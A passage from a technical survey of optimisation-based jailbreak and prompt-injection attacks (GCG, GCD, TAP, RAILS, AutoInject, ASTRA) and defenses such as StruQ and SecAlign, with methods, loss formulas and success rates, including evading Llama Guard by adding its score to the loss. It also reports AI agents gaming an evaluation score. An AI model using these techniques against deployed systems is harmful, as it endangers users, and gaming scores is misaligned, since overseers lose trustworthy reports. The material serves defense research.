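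Turbal and colleagues also built an attack that gets past the filter. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD) keeps GCG's exact test but takes its candidates from a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The prompt starts as 80 masked tokens. At each step, the attack:

1. picks 20 positions at random and asks the diffusion model for its 32 most likely tokens at each;
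2. draws 64 candidates from these 640 options;
3. has the diffusion model fill any remaining masks with a quick draft, since the victim can't read masks;
4. keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, which includes a penalty for high perplexity.

GCD succeeded on 71% to 100% of 48 harmful requests, depending on the model, and the perplexity filter stopped none of its successful attacks. Turbal and colleagues then added the output of Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts, to the loss. With Llama Guard in place, GCD still succeeded 65% to 98% of the time, while GCG never succeeded.

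The comparison with GCG is not quite fair. GCD generated full answers from many successful prompts and used other models to pick the best. Turbal and colleagues also limited each attack to an hour and stored the target models' weights at reduced precision to save memory, which hurt GCG. On Llama-3-8B, GCG had a success rate of 0% at reduced precision and 25% at full precision.

GCD needs the probabilities the victim model assigns to the target output, but not the model's gradients. It is relevant to gradient attacks because it shows that an optimised string can be readable. A filter that catches the gibberish current attacks produce is still an in-band defense, and an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the loss.

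### One test for every method

Researchers usually choose the models and compute budgets for testing their own optimisers, so their success rates are hard to compare. Panfilov and colleagues ran 33 earlier methods on one task with the same amount of computation. The attacker chooses 15 tokens, with no request or other text around them, to make the model output a target sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary.

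A random target measures how well the optimiser searches. A jailbreak attack can do well by exploiting a weakness in refusal training or by picking a phrase the model was already inclined to say, but neither helps with ten unrelated tokens. The task is known to be possible, since 15 tokens leave room for an instruction to repeat the ten.

The table gives the average loss per target token on targets that the methods' developers, human or AI, had not used. A lower loss is better for the attacker. A loss of 4.43 means a typical probability of about 1% per token, and a loss of 1.85 means about 16%.

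| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 4.44 |
| ADC (Hu and colleagues) | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| Merged swaps (Jia and colleagues) | 6.58 | 3.56 | 3.88 |
| Momentum (Zhang and Wei) | 6.18 | 3.42 | 3.85 |
| Rescaled gradients (Li and colleagues) | 4.05 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| GCG, tuned settings | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
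| Best tuned earlier method | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Best agent-designed method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

For the tuned rows, a standard program called Optuna tried 100 combinations of settings for each method on Qwen. The best tuned method combined rescaled gradients with the second technique from Li and colleagues.

Tuning alone improved GCG from 4.43 to 3.26, which is better than merged swaps or momentum at their default settings and about as good as rescaled gradients. Tuning GCG could therefore have produced some of the gains that later methods made over it, and Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers to compare new attacks with tuned versions of old ones. The method from *Exploiting the Index Gradients*, which changes several tokens at once without testing them separately, averaged 5.18, worse than default GCG. Continuous relaxation did not help on average either, although ADC did extremely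 well on one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

### Agents that write the optimiser

Panfilov and colleagues then gave an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and scores of all 33 methods and asked it to improve on them. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser to search for adversarial strings, ran it within a fixed compute budget and checked the score. People stepped in only if the agent got stuck or started gaming the score.

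In the main run of 100 experiments, the researchers moved the agent from Qwen to Llama-2 and then to Gemma whenever progress stalled. By the sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best result Optuna got by tuning 25 of the earlier methods. On Llama-2, however, the agent's best method did slightly worse than default GCG, even though the agent had worked on that model.

The new optimisers also worked on a task they had not been designed for, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B. This model is a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training to resist such attacks. In each of 50 test cases, the user gave a legitimate instruction, and the untrusted data contained an injection followed by 20 adversarial tokens. The attacker tried to make the model output a particular word instead of following the user. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in every case, while the best tuned earlier method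 succeeded in 82%. On the smaller 8B version, a method designed by another agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded in 92% of cases, and Claude's best succeeded in 84%.

The search algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but Panfilov and colleagues still optimised each string using Meta-SecAlign's own weights, so this was a white-box attack. They also did not filter out strings that would change when converted to text, so some might fail in a real file. The target was a single word, which is much easier to elicit than a payment call with the right account number.

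In a separate experiment, agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for other models. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, the best methods from two independent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

These figures come from a revised version of the study. Panfilov and colleagues had earlier reported 40% against at most 10% on the safeguard model, and 100% against 56% on Meta-SecAlign. The agents' lead on Meta-SecAlign narrowed in the revision because the researchers compared them with a much stronger method.

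### What the agents did

Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. Claude's most successful line of methods combined ADC's shrinking mixtures with the rescaled gradients of Li and colleagues, but rescaled them less strongly than the original method did. Kimi K2.6 independently found the same combination. It performed much better than either ingredient alone, which had average losses of 4.47 and 3.23. In one stretch, Claude made 46 variants of a single method that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as replacing some tokens at random when the loss had stopped falling.

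The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. When Panfilov and colleagues gave them only GCG, Claude's best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. The agents still had internet access in the GCG-only runs, and Claude used it to find one of the missing methods.

The agents also gamed the score. After about 95 versions in one of the safeguard runs, Claude ran out of real improvements. It began to exceed the limit on string length, search for lucky random starting points and start each run from the previous run's best string. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks did not get better on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed that the string was longer than the random target and copied the target into the starting string. This broke no rule and gave an almost perfect score,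 but the resulting method did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the best tuned earlier method.

Panfilov and colleagues caught these tricks because they kept some targets and requests hidden from the agents and read what the agents had written. Anyone who uses such a loop to test a defense needs similar precautions. *Heads of Security*, an October 2026 study of a defense inside the model, used a Claudini loop to develop its attack and describes fixing the string length, compute budget and success test in advance so that the agent could not change them.

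### What this means for testing a defense

A defense tested only against default GCG has been tested against a weak version of the attack. Tuning GCG's settings with a standard program was enough to close almost half the gap between the default and the best agent-designed method. The agents were not expensive either, as Panfilov and colleagues used ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, plus five data-centre GPUs per run.

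They argue that a defense should at least survive this kind of automated attack before anyone claims it is robust. That is a reasonable standard when the tester has the defense's weights, since a low success rate might otherwise reflect only a poor optimiser. But a stronger optimiser still needs a suitable loss. In all these experiments, the attacker was trying to control a model's output and could measure progress by that output's probability.

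## Gradient attacks compared with black-box search

The evidence is mixed on whether prompt injection attackers who have a model's weights are more dangerous than those who can only send it text. In several recent tests, attackers without gradients did as well as GCG or better, while in others gradients made an enormous difference. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected, 28 assume black-box access, which provides no gradients, and nine assume white-box access.

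### The case for gradients

An attacker with the weights can run the model privately and try every black-box attack as often as they like, without the victim or a hosting company noticing. Having the weights therefore can't make an attacker weaker, but it could make no difference if the extra methods it allows never beat black-box attacks.

The weights also let the attacker measure progress while every attempt is still failing. Suppose the reply the attacker wants has a probability of one in a billion, and a change to the planted text raises it to one in a million. The loss falls from 20.7 to 13.8, so the attacker knows to keep the change. Someone who can only read the model's replies would see no difference, and even after the change would need about a million attempts to see the desired reply once. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes this as the main difficulty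 in automating black-box injection, since most randomly generated injections fail outright and score zero.

However, this benefit comes from the model's probabilities, so an attacker who could see those but not the weights would get it too. Researchers call this gray-box access. Only the gradient provides GCG's ranking of all the possible token swaps.

### The case against

The ranking may be of little use, because the gradient only estimates what each swap will do. If the estimates are poor enough, GCG's shortlist is no better than a random selection, and the attack's progress comes entirely from the exact tests.

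A low loss also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. It means the model is likely to begin its reply with the target phrase. A chatbot may still refuse after that, and an agent may announce a bank transfer without making it, or send the money to the wrong account.

GCG also explores only a small region of possible texts. It changes one token at a time around an instruction that stays fixed, so it is unlikely to turn a blunt order into a convincing payment notice. That would take many coordinated changes, most of which would not lower the loss on their own, whereas a language model can rewrite the whole passage at once.

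### Adapting GCG to agents

Hofer and colleagues compared gradient attacks with black-box search on AgentDojo. In each of the benchmark's four settings, they chose five user tasks and four attacker goals and paired every task with every goal, for a total of 80 pairs. They attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

Hofer and colleagues had a language model turn each attacker goal into a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry it out, and used that sentence as GCG's target. The exact tool call is a harder target because agents write it in JSON, a data format that takes many tokens and in which one misplaced bracket can ruin the call. In a test on a smaller set of tasks, attacks targeting the agreement sentence succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% for the exact call. The sentence works as a target because the planted text states the goal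 in plain words and the agent's input already describes the tools, so an agent that has agreed to act can work out the call.

The position of the optimised tokens mattered even more. When Hofer and colleagues placed 15 tokens before the planted instruction and 15 after it, the attack succeeded about 14% of the time on the office tasks. It succeeded 8% of the time with all 30 tokens in front, and 3% of the time with all 30 at the end, where the original jailbreak put them.

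They filtered candidates for stable tokenisation, as nanoGCG does, and used only printable ASCII characters so the strings would survive the agent's file formats. Each search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 204,800 exact tests. They also optimised universal strings on 18 task pairs from three of the settings and held out the travel agency to test whether the strings worked in a new setting.

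### How TAP works

For the black-box search, Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), another method that began as a jailbreak. TAP uses an attacker model, here GPT-5, to write injections and an evaluator model, here the smaller GPT-5-mini, to score them.

1. The attacker model reads the user's task, the attacker's goal and a list of common tactics, such as posing as an administrator, and writes several injections.
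2. The agent runs with each injection in place.
3. The evaluator reads the agent's first response and scores it from 1 to 10, giving credit for partial progress.
4. The software keeps the eight injections with the best scores.
5. For each of these, the attacker model sees the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls, and writes three new versions.

The search runs for up to five rounds and stops early if an injection scores high enough. It tries at most 24 new injections per round, or 120 in total, which is less than a thousandth of the number of strings GCG tests.

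The evaluator's score replaces the loss, since it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure without access to any probabilities. The score is a crude substitute, though. On Qwen3-4B, the evaluator identified every attack that worked, but only 52% of the attacks it counted as successful had succeeded.

TAP also depends on the attacker model writing the injections it is asked for. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection or wrote one that warned the agent not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues roughly halved these failures by describing the work as a security assessment and having the evaluator give refusals the lowest scores.

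### TAP against GCG

Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times from different random starting points and tested each resulting injection six times. The table gives the results on Qwen3-4B and the average time per search on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU.

| Attack | ASR | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | 1.5 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | 21.9 |
| TAP with GPT-5, one task | 44.6% | 0.6 |
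| TAP with GPT-5, universal | 45.2% | 2.4 |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini, one task | 36.6% | |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini, universal | 10.7% | |

Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 11.2% for the bare instruction on the same model, and 9.7% when random tokens surround it. GCG therefore about doubled the rate of the bare instruction, while TAP with GPT-5 quadrupled it in much less time. However, the hours for TAP don't include the use of OpenAI's hardware to run GPT-5.

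TAP's lead depended on a strong attacker model. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, universal TAP succeeded less than half as often as universal GCG. The results show that GPT-5 wrote better injections than GCG could find. They don't show that black-box attackers are stronger than white-box ones, because an attacker with Qwen's weights could also have run TAP and then optimised extra tokens around its best injection. Hofer and colleagues didn't test that combination.

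The results also varied between settings. In Slack, where the bare instruction already worked about 25% of the time, single-task TAP reached about 67%. In the office suite, where the bare instruction almost never worked, universal GCG did at least as well as TAP. On the travel tasks, which neither universal attack had trained on, TAP transferred better. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's overall weakness to unstable optimisation at a reasonable compute budget, and suggest that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. They note that Nasr and colleagues (2025) also found gradient methods the least effective of the automated attacks they tried.

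Their results on GPT-5 support the point about meaning. TAP succeeded on it less than 5% of the time, although universal TAP worked at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs. GPT-5 mostly ignored injections that posed as orders from an administrator. The ones that worked looked like ordinary file or calendar content. In a task much like the bill example, the injection was written as the bill's own payment instructions. GPT-5 remarked that the account number looked unusual and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's details. GCG is unlikely to produce text like that because it surrounds a fixed instruction with gibberish.

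### Replacing the gradient with random guesses

TAP and GCG differ in so many ways that comparing them does little to isolate the gradient's effect. Hofer and colleagues therefore ran a second version of GCG that chose its candidate swaps at random but kept everything else the same, including the exact tests. On the Slack and office tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The random version worked at least once in four attempts on 67% of task pairs, compared with 50% for the gradient version.

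In this test, the gradient didn't help. The random version still used the model's probabilities to decide which swap to keep, so the result doesn't show that a black-box attacker would have done as well. The result also comes from one small model and two of the four settings.

In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) found much the same for jailbreaks. Their method, RAILS, randomly swaps tokens in the current string, computes the loss of each result and keeps the best. GCG does the same after using gradients to shortlist swaps, but RAILS needs only gray-box access. With 20-token strings and 250,000 tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

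The full version of RAILS succeeded on 80%. Most of that improvement came from changing how it chooses the final string. RAILS saves every candidate it tests. At the end, it takes the 50 with the lowest loss and the best one from each of 50 randomly chosen steps, tries all 100 on the open model, and uses a classifier to check which ones produce harmful answers. When Nurlanov and colleagues allowed only one string in the final attack, RAILS still succeeded on 78%. Choosing all 100 by lowest loss worked less well because many of those strings were nearly identical and tended to fail together.

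Nurlanov and colleagues also changed the loss. In their version, the loss for the $k$-th target token is

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the model's own reply has already departed from the target} \\ -\log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_k$ is the target token and $C$ is a large constant. The search therefore has to get the first token right before it gains anything from the second. They mixed this with the ordinary loss, and it made little difference to the success rate.

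They conclude that turning a low loss into a harmful answer matters more than having gradients. Their results show that a low loss is a poor predictor of success. But a GCG attacker could also save candidates and test them the same way, so the increase from 42% to 80% is not evidence against using gradients.

### Attackers that learn from their attempts

Chen and colleagues take the black-box approach further by training the attacker model. In their method, AutoInject, a small language model with 1.5 billion weights writes text to follow a plain instruction. The benchmark reports whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the texts that scored well. It compares each text with others from the same batch:

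$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for the $i$-th text, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If every text in the batch fails and gets a reward of zero, the numerator is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing.

To avoid this, Chen and colleagues add a comparison to the reward. GPT-4o-mini compares each new text with the best one so far to predict which is more likely to work. The probability it assigns to the new text becomes part of the reward, so a failed attempt still earns more reward if it looks more promising. This gives a black-box attacker a rough version of the feedback a white-box attacker gets from the loss.

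AutoInject succeeded on 42.5% of task pairs on Qwen3-4B, with at most 260 attempts per pair. GCG succeeded on 23.0%, and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier injections succeeded on 40.0%. TAP with GPT-5 did slightly better than all three, so AutoInject's advantage on this small model is unclear.

The difference was larger on a harder target. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded 36.6% of the time and the evolutionary search 13.9%. AutoInject's rate fell to 25.0% without the comparisons, 19.4% without training, and 17.4% without either. On GPT-4.1-nano, which was much easier to attack, removing both reduced the rate only from 97.7% to 90.5%. Feedback on failed attempts therefore helps most when successes are rare.

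AutoInject is black-box because it needs no weights or probabilities from the victim's model, but it does need to know whether each attempt worked. Someone who plants text in a stranger's bill may get only one try and never learn the result. They would have to practise on their own account with the same agent, or on a different model.

### Tests on documents

Two studies compare GCG with black-box or hand-written attacks on models that read documents but don't use tools. They reach opposite conclusions.

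*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box attack in which a language model rewrites an injection using ten strategies. The model makes the injection subtler if a defense catches it and more forceful if the victim ignores it. The table compares this attack with GCG on a task where the victim summarises news articles.

| Defense | ASR, black-box rewriting | ASR, GCG |
|---|---|---|
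| None | 100% | 63% |
| PromptGuard, a classifier that flags injections | 99% | 56% |
| DataFilter, which removes injections from the text | 68% | 4% |
| SecAlign++, which trains the model to ignore injections | 44% | 86% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that their attack outperforms white-box optimisation. It did against most of the defenses they tested, but GCG was almost twice as successful as their attack against SecAlign++, the one defense that changes the victim model itself. SecAlign++ builds on a Llama model, while the default victim was Qwen3-4B, so comparing results with and without this defense also means comparing two different base models. This may be why GCG did better with the defense than without it. GCG's low score against DataFilter may only mean that its loss didn't take the filter into account.

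Geng and colleagues also adapted TAP, but it performed much worse than it did for Hofer and colleagues. On a question-answering task with no defense, TAP succeeded 85% of the time, slightly less often than the bare instruction (86%), while Geng and colleagues' own attack always succeeded. Results from a single implementation of TAP or GCG are therefore weak evidence about black-box or white-box attacks in general.

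*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on documents of thousands of tokens or more, and calls optimisation a strictly stronger threat than hand-written injections. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG succeeded on 81% of email summaries and 92% of code reviews, while the best hand-written attack, which poses as someone in authority, succeeded on 70% and 87%. But the paper's tests of defenses report 97% and 94% for the same hand-written attack on the same undefended model, which would put it ahead of GCG. Both attacks succeeded every time on paper reviews and job applications, so those tasks don't show which is stronger either.

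### Where the gradient made a large difference

The best evidence that gradients help comes from the equal-compute test in *Claudini*, in which each method had to make a model output ten random tokens. GCG's average loss per target token was 4.43, while RAILS averaged 13.01 and the other three methods classed as gradient-free averaged between 10.5 and 15.7. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's loss was 3.6 and RAILS's was 10.5. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8, so RAILS had made hardly any progress.

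This looks inconsistent with the near tie between GCG and basic RAILS on jailbreaks. The number of tests can't explain the difference. By a rough calculation, the compute budget in *Claudini* allows 200,000 to 300,000 forward passes through a model with seven billion weights, and Nurlanov and colleagues used 250,000 tests. Both studies also included a Llama-2 model of that size. RAILS nearly matched GCG in jailbreaking it, but on random targets RAILS had a loss of 11.1, compared with 4.2 for GCG. The most obvious remaining difference between the studies is the target.

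Random targets test only the search for tokens, the part of an attack where a gradient should help most. *Claudini* warns that a method can rank poorly on random targets and still work well for its intended purpose.

### A possible reconciliation

None of these studies varied the target, the optimiser, the compute and how hard the victim was to attack together, so what follows is inferred from comparing the studies.

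The purpose of the gradient is to increase the share of useful swaps among those the attacker tests. If a fraction $f$ of all possible swaps would lower the loss, the chance of finding at least one in 512 random tests is

$$1 - (1-f)^{512}$$

The table shows the results for three values of $f$, with and without a gradient that makes useful swaps ten times as common in the shortlist. The factor of ten is invented for illustration.

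| Share of all swaps that help | Chance of finding one, random | Chance of finding one, with gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 40% |

The gradient adds little when useful token swaps are common, because random tests find one at almost every step. When useful swaps are rare, most random steps achieve nothing. Models readily write sentences agreeing to a request, so many different changes to the input could make such a sentence more likely, but far fewer will make ten unrelated tokens more likely. This would explain why random search kept up with GCG on jailbreaks and agent tasks but failed on random targets.

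The same reasoning applies to attacks that rewrite whole sentences. If ordinary persuasion often works on a model, an attacker model soon finds a successful injection and has little need for a loss. A loss is more useful when persuasion rarely works, because it shows which failed attempts came closest. GCG's success against SecAlign++ fits this pattern, as does its relatively good result on the office tasks. The travel tasks don't fit, since the bare instruction rarely worked there either and TAP still did better than GCG.

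Hofer and colleagues tested GCG, but the best methods in *Claudini* are much better at searching. GCG's 24.1% success rate on Qwen3-4B is therefore probably well below what a white-box attacker could achieve now.

It's hard to say how much better, because *Claudini* didn't test tool calls. Its perfect score against Meta-SecAlign-70B was for making the model output a single word. AutoInject, which had to make the same model take real actions, succeeded 21.9% of the time on a set of especially hard AgentDojo tasks, compared with 3.1% for the best hand-written attack.

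An exact tool call is probably harder to force than an agreeable sentence but easier than a random target. Its brackets and field names are predictable, but an account number is close to random unless the model can copy it from the planted text. Gradients should therefore help most when an attacker has to force exact arguments and can't state them in that text. The 5% success rate for exact calls doesn't rule out such an advantage, because it came from standard GCG.

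### Closed models

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, gradients can help an attacker only through a transfer attack. Hofer and colleagues tested such attacks with GCG strings optimized on Qwen3-4B. They used 20 task pairs and included only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which is why that model's success rates in the table are higher than before.

| Model | ASR, strings for one task | ASR, universal strings |
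|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the strings kept roughly a third to three quarters of their success rate, even on models almost 60 times larger. They nearly always failed on models from other companies. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model if attackers can get the weights of a smaller model from the same family, because they can do the compute-heavy optimisation on that one. This is a problem for anyone who runs an agent on a large open model.

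Other attacks show the same gap between open and closed models. Hofer and colleagues cite a public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. Their own test used only one source model, and they note that optimising on several at once might improve transfer.

For that purpose, doing without gradients is an advantage. Gradients from several models are difficult to add up if the models use different tokenisers. RAILS only needs each model's loss, so it can convert the string to text, tokenise it separately for each model and add up the losses. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised jailbreak strings this way on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen models. The strings succeeded on 51.2% of requests to Gemini Pro, compared with 12.5% for transferred GCG strings. Adding Llama-3 to the group raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%, slightly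 above GCG's 19.5%. Strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, probably because longer strings depend more on quirks of the source models. RAILS could try up to 20 strings on each request, and the closed models tested are old.

An attacker can also develop attacks directly on a closed model instead of an open one. Chen and colleagues ran AutoInject against several closed models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 58.0% of AgentDojo's 949 cases, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written attack. On GPT-5-nano, it succeeded in 11.5%, compared with 1.6%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested only on the banking tasks, it succeeded 12.6% of the time.

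Some of these injections transferred from one closed model to another. Chen and colleagues tested texts optimised on GPT-5-nano against two other models, using eight task pairs from all four settings. The texts succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini. In a second test, with one fixed goal and all 16 banking tasks, the success rate was 45.0% on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Transfer between closed models can work far better than GCG's transfer from Qwen, but it varies so much with the task that an attacker couldn't rely on it without testing.

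## Gradient attacks on defenses inside the model

In-band defenses leave the decision to a model that reads the attacker's text. In the bill example, a developer can train the model until the probability of paying the attacker is tiny for the injections in the training data. But the trained model is still a differentiable function of its input, so an attacker with the weights can compute which tokens would raise that probability again.

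A classifier that screens the bill first has the same weakness. It gives the text a score, and the attacker can include that score in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{call}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{call}}$ is the token-forcing loss for the payment call, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}$ is low when the classifier labels the bill harmless, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Turbal and colleagues got prompts past Llama Guard this way. An out-of-band check that looks up an account number in a list gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

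Repeated attacks on two in-band defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, show how much a published success rate depends on the attack used.

### StruQ and its reserved delimiters

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense modelled on the parameterised SQL query. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately, and ordinary software joins them with delimiters made of special tokens reserved for this purpose. Before joining them, the software deletes anything in the data that would become one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter could join the two halves of another. An attacker who writes only the data therefore can't forge a delimiter.

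The model still has to learn what the delimiters mean. Chen and colleagues took models with no instruction training and trained them on a standard set of instructions and replies. They left half the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added an instruction from a different example to the end of the data. Sometimes they put a fake reply before the added instruction to make the first task look finished. The correct answer was always the reply to the genuine instruction.

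This training worked well against handwritten injections. Some succeeded 96% of the time on undefended models, but none succeeded more than 2% of the time with StruQ. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on a Llama model and from 100% to 36% on a Mistral model. GCG's fell only from 97% to 58% on the Llama model and from 99% to 56% on the Mistral model. The software kept forged delimiters out in all of these tests, so the failures came from the part of the defense the model had to learn.

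### SecAlign and the reply to avoid

StruQ's training makes the right reply more likely. A model can write so many different replies, however, that this does little to make the attacker's preferred one less likely. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore showed the model both replies and trained it to prefer the right one. The loss, from a common method called direct preference optimization, is

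$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta (r_w - r_l)}\big), \qquad r_w = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w)}, \qquad r_l = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_l)}$$

where $y_w$ is the reply to the user's instruction and $y_l$ is the reply to the injected one. For an input that contains an injection, $p_{\text{new}}$ gives a reply's probability under the model in training, and $p_{\text{old}}$ gives its probability under the model as it was before. $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more likely than it was before training and $y_l$ becomes less likely.

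On one Llama model, the average log-probability of the reply to the injection was about −140 after StruQ's training and about −300 after SecAlign's. GCG succeeded 84% of the time on an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 4% of the time with StruQ and never with SecAlign.

Neither defense trained on optimised strings. When developers train image classifiers to resist attack, they look for the worst input at every step of training:

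$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{s} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, s)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is whatever the attacker adds to the input $x$, and the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to do as well as possible against the worst $s$. GCG could approximate the worst $s$ for a language model, but it took over 30 minutes per example. Chen and colleagues estimated that using it in training would take thousands of GPU hours even for a small dataset, so they trained on simple injections instead. GCG's low success rates against SecAlign therefore depended on training with plain sentences also making the model resist gibberish. Chen and colleagues warned that future attacks might get past SecAlign and recommended combining it with other defenses, including ones outside the model.

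### The published rates did not hold

Later researchers ran GCG against the same defenses and got much higher success rates, partly because of an apparent mistake in the original tests. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that the original code computed GCG's loss with one prompt template and tested the finished strings with another. An attacker would not normally optimise a string for a layout that the victim doesn't use.

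Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, also ran standard GCG before trying an attack of their own. The table gives its success rate, in percent, in making each model begin its reply with a particular word.

| Defense and model | Published with SecAlign | Audit | Pandya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 4 | 42 | 57.5 |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 15 | 88 | 70 |
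| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 0 | 6 | 12.5 |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 1 | 18 | 32.5 |

The three columns come from 208, 50 and 40 examples, so the differences between the last two may be due to chance. SecAlign still did far better than StruQ in every test, but it no longer looked close to immune.

StruQ and SecAlign did worse on other tasks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) scores attacks from 0 to 1. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG scored above 0.80 against StruQ on two benchmarks, and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them, MMLU-PI. The published figures for the same model were 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign. An adaptive version of GCG, which gave the injection a structured prompt like those the defenses use, scored about 0.20 higher than ordinary GCG against both defenses on the other benchmark, OpenPromptInjection. These scores aren't directly comparable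 with the percentages in the table, but they show that a defense that looks strong when the attacker wants the model to output one fixed word can be much weaker when the attacker wants something else.

### Optimising attention instead of output

Pandya and colleagues first tested whether GCG's gradient helped in this setting. On 50 examples, they compared GCG with a version that chose its candidate swaps at random, using the same starting strings, number of steps and number of exact tests. The two versions won about equally often, and the average difference in final loss was close to zero. Hofer and colleagues found much the same on agents. A better optimiser might have given a different result, but Pandya and colleagues concluded that the token-forcing loss was a poor guide and replaced it for most of the search.

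Their replacement uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, often more than a thousand, and each gives every earlier token a weight. The weights in one head add up to 1. If the injected instruction were the only text in the input, the model would simply follow it, so the attacker looks for a string that makes the heads concentrate on that instruction and neglect everything else. The loss is

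$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h} w_h \Big(1 - \sum_{j \in J} a^{(h)}_j\Big)$$

where $a^{(h)}_j$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, $J$ is the set of tokens in the injected instruction, and $w_h$ reflects how much the head matters. If a head gives the instruction 20% of its attention, its part of the sum is 0.8 times $w_h$. If the string raises that share to 70%, the figure falls to 0.3.

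The attack, called ASTRA, has three stages.

1. Run the model on sample prompts and use gradients to measure how strongly each head's attention affects the probability of the target output. Ignore the 75% of heads with the least effect.
2. Run GCG with the attention loss, for 350 steps in the example they plot.
3. Take the best string so far and continue with the ordinary token-forcing loss, for another 150 steps.

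The next table compares ASTRA and standard GCG as attacks on SecAlign, again in percent. The first column gives the number of adversarial tokens before and after the injected instruction.

| Tokens | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 10 + 20 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 15 + 20 | 45 | 72.5 | 70 | 82.5 |

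ASTRA did best in every row, though its lead for Llama-3 in the first row was only three of 40 examples. It also ran about half as fast as GCG, so GCG might have closed some of the gap if given equal time. On StruQ, ASTRA succeeded on 18 of the 29 examples where GCG had failed.

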